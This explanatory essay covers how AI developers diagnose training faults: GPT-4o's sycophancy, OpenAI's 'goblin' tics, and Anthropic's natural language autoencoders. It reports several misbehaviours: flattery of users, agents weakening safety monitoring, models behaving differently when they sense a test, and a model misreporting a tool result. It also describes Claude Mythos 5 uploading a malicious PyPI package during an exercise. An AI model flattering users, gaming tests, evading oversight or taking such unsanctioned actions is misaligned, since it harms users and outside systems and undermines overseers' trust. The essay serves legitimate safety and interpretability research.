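On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days. On the night of Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

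The update had passed a fairly thorough review. It did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is tentative. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

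A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering reply 1 point less than a plain one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 in favour of flattery. The flattering reply still scores 0.6 lower with one change and 0.2 lower with two. With all three it scores 0.2 higher, so training makes the model more flattering. Developers who tested the changes one at a time would miss the problem. If they later removed one change at a time from the finished update, removing any of the three would fix it, so each would look like the sole cause.

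OpenAI's account mentions no retraining of this kind and no use of the model's internals. The rollback removed the fault without either, so the proposed cause remains a reasonable guess. A sycophancy direction might have revealed the change before release, but so would a few hundred suitable prompts and a scoring rule. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and decided that behavioural problems can block a launch even when the metrics look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, also promised changes to training and system prompts.

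### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a sillier fault with a better-documented cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

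Nobody was very alarmed until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common. OpenAI then found that they were concentrated in conversations using the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

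The system prompt could explain part of the difference, but not why the habit was growing from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared the rewards for answers to the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task matters because whimsical tasks might both prompt more mentions of goblins and earn higher rewards.

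This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training the mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because reinforcement learning does not confine a behaviour to the setting where it was rewarded, and because some of the model's answers then became SFT data for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

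OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tested it in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to that model's prompt.

The diagnosis required only word counts and reward comparisons. An SAE might well have had a goblin feature, but searching for the word takes less work and is more accurate. The evidence for the cause is good, but OpenAI does not report an ablation in which it retrained a model with only that reward removed. The reward may also have favoured playful answers in general, which happened to contain goblins. In that case the filter would remove the word but leave the style, much as Gemini's inherited traits persisted after the most obvious examples were removed. Removing the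 word may be all OpenAI wants. OpenAI reports no figures for a model trained after the repair.

### Reading transcripts

In 2025, Google DeepMind also used black-box methods to investigate apparent self-preservation in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and remedied it by clarifying the prompt rather than changing the model. That year, Anthropic traced a Claude model's invented details to documents about fictional misaligned AI. Invented details can be easier to trace because, when a distinctive name or event appears in only one set of documents, an ordinary text search can identify the source.

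Developers are starting to automate the reading of transcripts. NVIDIA's AutoFA, from November 2026, analyses transcripts of failed runs to find out why they failed, and NVIDIA found that some of the failures were due to errors in the benchmark. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces AgentRx, a similar tool that looks for the critical step at which an agent's run went wrong. Microsoft released it with 115 hand-annotated failed runs so that others can measure how often such tools pick the right step.

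Errors in a benchmark matter for training as well as testing. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) lists ambiguous specifications, unreliable tests and broken environments as possible defects in a task. If developers use the same tasks for reinforcement learning, the model loses reward for failures it did not cause, and this noise distorts what it learns. A tool that analyses transcripts could therefore find the source of a training fault before the fault appears. It is less useful afterwards, because finding the step where an agent went wrong does not show which data or reward made that error likely.

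Behavioural investigation can also fail to find an answer. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

### Test awareness in Claude

Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the model's internals to check the behavioural tests, and exposed misaligned behaviour that the ordinary scores had missed. The experiment measured the fault but did not repair it.

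According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers concluded that Sonnet 4.5's behaviour was not malicious, and compared it to people who behave better when someone is watching. The steering result is evidence that awareness of being tested affected what the model did, which fits that view but does not establish it. Reducing the awareness could worsen the behaviour of a model that behaved well out of habit and needed a reminder, but also of one that behaved well in order to pass.

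Anthropic used the same approach in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that it built the direction by subtracting the activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested. The audit also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), Anthropic's tool for putting activations into words.

### Natural language autoencoders

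In an NLA, the copy of the model that describes an activation receives it in place of a word in its prompt and writes up to about 500 tokens. The copy that rebuilds the activation is cut off at the layer the activation came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

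where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average. A tool that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Both copies first train on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text. When the researchers skipped this stage in early experiments, some descriptions turned into gibberish even though the reconstruction score rose. Training on the summaries brings the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

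The tool helped trace a training fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the tool's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker before the word "vodka", the obvious cue, appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then checked five transcripts, each with a different language. In each, the descriptions included the language the model would switch to well before it switched, and almost never included any other foreign language.

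This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from faint clues. The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the SFT data into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

The investigation was well done, but it may not have needed to examine the model's internals. The fault was a Russian answer to an English prompt, so a developer could have run language-detection software over the SFT data and listed every mismatched pair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report trying this. They also do not report retraining without the malformed examples, so those examples are a likely but unproven cause.

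The descriptions helped trace a second fault to the training data. On some maths problems, Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its own working repeatedly gave 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they used the tool to test this.

A third case concerned possible deception. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Judging by its output alone, it could have deliberately misreported the tool's result or given that result too little weight. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the result, which the researchers took as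 a sign that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to hide it.

They checked this with an attribution graph, a circuit-tracing method that estimates how SAE features affect a particular answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool call and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. This is the most persuasive of the three uses, because the two white-box methods work differently and the competing explanations call for different repairs. A developer who mistook the behaviour for deception might train the model to be more honest, when the right repair was to train it to mention surprising tool results.

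### Checking the descriptions

A description that allows accurate reconstruction can still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the model's input text and found a substantial rate of false claims, which further training did not reduce. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history might name a source that does not appear in it. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and check important findings by other means.

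Claims about a model's suspicions are harder to check because nobody can look up what the model represents, so the researchers changed the situation and observed whether the descriptions changed as expected. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of a test. Steering Opus 4.6 towards or away from evaluation awareness shifted the share of test-aware transcripts in the expected direction on all six evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise.

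Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its measure indicated awareness of being tested in 16 per cent of transcripts from a destructive coding test, where the model never voiced any suspicion, and on 26 per cent of problems from a popular coding benchmark. The figure was below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

These percentages are useful for comparing one test with another, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. Counting a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions qualifies makes the measure sensitive to small error rates. If each description had an independent chance $p$ of a false alarm, the share of transcripts wrongly counted would be

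$$1 - (1-p)^{50},$$

which is about 5 per cent when $p$ is only one in a thousand. The measure can also miss awareness that is plain to see. On a blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had expressed in its own writing, and even tokens right next to the written suspicion had descriptions that did not mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test might also work. They prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, and because the answer depends on the model's honesty. Both reasons are sensible, but a comparison of the two methods would be better. They also name a linear probe as an alternative but don't test it here.

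Researchers compared tools for diagnosing a planted fault. AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An agent won if it discovered that this motive lay behind the model's various odd behaviours. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents without one won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA helped agents see what the odd behaviours had in common, but it did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

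The NLA gave no further benefit when agents could search the pretraining text, which included documents about the biases. A query such as "reward model" often led them to the answer almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse than those with the pretraining text alone, because they assumed that the fault came from a later stage and mostly looked there. A company debugging its own model has the training data, so the test without data access is most relevant when the data is too large to search or when no particular documents caused the fault.

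NLAs are also expensive. The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. That is only about $1,150 at the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier for Olmo 3, but larger models cost more, and reading the activations adds to the cost. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces about 5 million tokens of text, and the researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical. An agent's run can be far longer, so someone has to choose which parts to read.

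### Motive in the cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic also used NLAs to investigate the break-ins by Claude models during security exercises in 2026. The prompts had described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic first said that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

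The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Throughout the run, the model's chain of thought described the internet as simulated.

Black-box tests gave good reason to doubt that description. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had treated about 1 per cent that way. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to the upload, adding evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original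 route to the upload only when the researchers added an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

Internal evidence bore on the narrower question of whether the model had doubts it did not write down. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It registered words of uncertainty, such as "probably", at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control. In 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning called the environment a simulation, NLA descriptions described the environment as real.

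Both results are weak evidence of unspoken doubt. The 44 actions are hard to interpret without knowing how often the descriptions call a simulated environment real. A description may also reflect the text the model has just read, such as a genuine payment page, more than any conclusion the model has drawn. Anthropic raises a similar problem with descriptions of the model's answers to follow-up questions, about 4 per cent of which seemed to indicate rationalisation. A phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may just accurately summarise an answer in which the model argues for continuing.

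The researchers looked for a comparison group for a second model, which Anthropic uses only for research. They asked what the model would do if it knew its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would stop, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, and 10 of the 210 had stable signs of rationalisation in their descriptions. The researchers found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that group was only the remaining 15 answers to the question, this means little, because at a rate of 10 in 210, one would expect to find no signs in 15 answers about half the time.

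Anthropic regards the internal evidence on Mythos 5 as inconclusive on its own. It trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The contrast between 79 and 1 per cent is much more informative than anything the internal tools found. It supports the conclusion that the context biased the model's reading of the evidence, which could happen without the model knowing the truth and concealing it.

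Anthropic also looked for a cause in training but found no definitive one. It found that adding more alignment training environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and its newer models do better on that test. As with GPT-4o, the developers could improve the behaviour before they understood its cause.

### Which cases reach the public

Companies choose which investigations to write up, and a solved case usually makes a better story than an abandoned one. Suppose a tool finds the cause in 10 of 100 investigations, and the company publishes 8 of the successes and 2 of the failures. Readers would see a success rate of 80 per cent when the real rate is 10 per cent. Companies do publish some failures, such as the search for a cause of Mythos 5's reasoning, but that case involved a break-in at an outside company, which the developer probably had to explain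 whether or not the investigation succeeded.

Selection also affects which methods a report includes. OpenAI's goblin story does not mention examining the model's internals, but someone may have tried that and found nothing useful. The NLA's developers wrote Anthropic's account of the language switching, and they had no particular reason to say so if a text search would have worked as well.

Few of the cases involve both approaches to the same question, and the white-box and black-box cases involve different kinds of fault. Developers can count mentions of goblins in a model's output, but not suspicions that the model leaves out of it. If developers use internals mainly on the hardest faults, white-box methods could have a lower success rate than black-box ones and still be the better choice for those faults. The cybersecurity assessment applied both to one question, and the black-box evidence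 was stronger. A fairer test would have two teams start on each new fault at the same time, one with access to internals and one without, and record the hours each team took and whether retraining confirmed its answer.

Outsiders can't repeat most of this work because they lack the training data, the rewards and the intermediate checkpoints. Even access to the finished model may not be enough. In one NLA experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, turned the edit into a steering vector, and made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect, so this was a proper causal test. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and sampling, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public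 interface.

Outside investigators can check some of the evidence. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, an independent evaluator, access to further transcripts and to its staff. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report. With a transcript, others can dispute Anthropic's reading of what the model wrote, but to dispute its reading of the activations they would need the weights, or at least a way to run their own tools on them. Anthropic has released its NLA code and trained NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can test the method on those models, including on faults whose cause they already know.
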